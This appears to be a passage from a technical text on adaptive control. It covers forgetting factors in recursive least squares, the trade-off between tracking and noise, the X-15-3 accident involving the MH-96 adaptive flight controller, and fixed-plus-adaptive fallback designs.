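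Rohrs and colleagues found that filtering, a more obvious remedy for a problem caused by fast dynamics, doesn't work. A low-pass filter on the plant's output leaves the basic problem in place, and a filter on the error only lowers the frequency at which an input destabilises the loop.

These changes limit the harm from an effect missing from the model, but they don't identify the effect. To choose the dead zone, leakage or range well, the designer needs some information about the neglected dynamics, such as the largest safe gain. Designing a robust controller requires the same kind of information.

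### Parameters that move

A model can have the right form and still become wrong when its parameters change. Recursive least squares can follow such changes with its forgetting factor λ. An observation that is i steps old gets a weight of λⁱ, and the weights add up to

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ).

With λ = 0.98, the total weight is 50, so the estimate never uses more than the equivalent of about 50 fully weighted observations, however long the system runs.

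The earlier motor example shows what this costs. The engineer repeats one-volt tests, and each force measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 1 N. Without forgetting, the standard error after n tests is 1/√n, which reaches 0.01 N per volt after 10,000. With forgetting, it levels off at

√((1 − λ)/(1 + λ)),

which is 0.10 for λ = 0.98. An uncertainty set of two standard errors on each side can therefore never become narrower than ±0.20. A robust controller that uses this set has to remain somewhat cautious for as long as it runs.

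In return, the estimate can follow a change. Suppose the motor suddenly loses a fifth of its strength and drops from 5 to 4 N per volt. Ignoring noise, the estimate is still too high by λⁿ after n further tests. Until that error is smaller than the half-width of the set, the set excludes the true value:

| λ | Total weight, in observations | Half-width of the set in the long run | Tests until the set contains the new value |
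|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.46 | 8 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.20 | 80 |
| 0.998 | 500 | 0.06 | about 1,380 |

With λ = 0.98, a controller that takes 100 measurements a second guards against the wrong set for 0.8 seconds. The set does not widen during this time, because its width depends on how many observations it reflects, not on whether they still apply.

With steady drift, the estimate always lags behind the true value. If the true value moves by δ per test and the memory is m = 1/(1 − λ) observations, the lag is about mδ, and the variance due to noise is about 1/(2m). The total squared error, m²δ² + 1/(2m), is smallest when m³ = 1/(4δ²). For a drift of 0.001 N per volt per test, the best memory is 63 observations, and the typical error is then 0.11. More data can't reduce this error, because older observations reflect earlier values of the parameter.

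For sudden changes, the engineer can keep a long memory and discard it only when recent prediction errors are too large. After the drop from 5 to 4, the average of ten prediction errors would be about three standard errors away from zero, so a detector could respond within about ten tests. Detecting a drop of 0.1 equally clearly would take about 1,000 tests. Restarting also discards everything learned from earlier tests, so the controller has to become cautious again immediately.

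### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15, an American rocket aircraft, flew from 1959 to 1968. On some flights it climbed to where the air was so thin that its tail surfaces had almost no effect, then re-entered at several times the speed of sound. The same surfaces had a strong effect lower down. In the standard atmosphere, air is nearly 90 times as dense at 36 km as at 70 km, so a fixed control gain that suits one altitude will be badly wrong at the other.

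One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive system called the MH-96. It raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, which showed that the loop was at the edge of instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. It did this without estimating how effective the control surfaces were. The high gain made the aircraft respond to the pilot much as a simple reference model would.

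NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reviews the system's 65 flights and is largely favourable. The aircraft responded nearly the same way in essentially all aerodynamic conditions, and the designers hadn't needed accurate aerodynamic data. The greatest improvement came during re-entry, when conditions changed most. But the pilot's commands and stray signals sometimes lowered the gain at the wrong moment. The gain could also rise above the critical level, where mechanical and electrical limits in the controls made the aircraft's motions diverge.

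On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reports that one minute after launch, arcing in the motor of an experimental probe disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Lights warned Adams of faults in the flight-data computer and the instruments. The aircraft began to yaw slowly to the right while he carried out planned manoeuvres, and ground controllers repeatedly told him the flight looked good.

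Eight seconds after the electrical disturbance ended, Adams reported that he was in a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns and entered an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces to the ends of their travel at their maximum rate. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the MH-96 played a part in the breakup, because the oscillating surfaces produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. They describe the system's tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as already known. They attribute the start of the accident to other causes. Managers hadn't required environmental tests of the experimental equipment whose arcing set off the accident. Adams had no reliable source of backup data at high altitude, and his main attitude display had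 two modes that he could confuse. Barshi and colleagues think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground controllers had aborted it when they saw clear signs of malfunction. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, also emphasise that electrical, instrument and control failures together affected the pilot's decisions.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky describe how the interaction between the aircraft and its controller might have led to the crash. Their earlier conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, describes a simulation in which the electrical fault removes 80% of the right tail surface's effectiveness. The simulated aircraft drifts in heading, departs from its planned path, spins and dives, and its adaptive gain system enters a limit cycle. In their explanation,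 the sudden change took the aircraft too far from the dynamics assumed in the design for gain adjustment to compensate.

This is good evidence that the controller could fail this way, but weaker evidence that it did. Dydek and colleagues assumed the 80% loss and reconstructed the events from radio transcripts instead of recorded flight data. Their simulation didn't reproduce the excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre or the recovery from the spin. The limit cycle is the part of their account that agrees best with the later NASA work.

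They also designed a modern replacement controller and simulated it with the same fault. It starts from a fixed set of gains for different flight conditions and adds an adaptive correction. When a control surface reaches its limit, the controller calculates how much of the error this causes and adapts only to the rest, because changing the gains can't remove an error caused by a surface that can't move further. The simulated aircraft recovered and completed its manoeuvre.

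The simulated fault was a loss of control effectiveness, and the new controller's equations include an unknown loss of this kind. The test therefore shows that the controller can adapt to a change its designers had allowed for. It doesn't include the misleading displays, the missed warnings or any other kind of fault, so it doesn't support a claim as strong as the one Dydek and colleagues infer, that with controllers designed today all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely.

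Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the crash the only aerospace accident in which a crew died on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. But one accident is weak evidence about relative risk. The MH-96 was used on 65 of the programme's 199 flights, so even if all flights had been equally dangerous, a single fatal accident would have had about a one-in-three chance of happening on an MH-96 flight.

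### Fallbacks in flight

Most of the MH-96's components had two channels, and monitors made the system fail safe when a component broke. NASA reports that pilots generally didn't notice electronic failures in flight, because the redundancy, the monitors and the gain adjustment compensated for them. The redundancy doesn't protect against a fault in the adaptive rule itself, however, since both channels follow the same rule. A gain that compensates for a failure can also hide it from the pilot.

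The aircraft could also fly without the adaptive system, because the designers kept the mechanical connection between the stick and the surfaces. Control without augmentation was the same as in the basic aircraft. This fallback depended on the pilot to disengage the MH-96. Adams was supposed to do so when he switched to direct control of the small rockets that steered the aircraft at high altitude. Barshi and colleagues find that he probably forgot, under an extremely high workload, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation.

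An automatic switch avoids this dependence. GRAM, for example, blends adaptive and robust behaviour on a walking robot. Its switch responds to unfamiliar histories, so it might not detect a loop that is slowly losing stability while its history still looks familiar. In the Rohrs example, the output appears steady while the gain K drifts from 0.65 to 17, so monitoring only the output would trigger the switch too late. Monitoring the gain could allow K to be returned to 0.65 as soon as it passed 10, while the loop was still stable.

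The X-15's adaptive system had a natural limit on its influence because its actuators could move the control surfaces only part of the way. In pitch, the designers added a loop that gave the system the full range. A narrower range would have made the system less able to adapt to thin air, but the pilot would have had less to overcome when the system went wrong.

Combining a fixed controller with a limited adaptive one keeps robust control's advantage in certification, because an inspector can check the fixed part in advance. She can also test the adaptive part at the edges of its permitted range. She would still have to show that the switch acts early enough for the fixed controller to recover. For the X-15-3, that means recovering from an inverted dive at more than four times the speed of sound, with 17 seconds between the start of the oscillation and the break-up.
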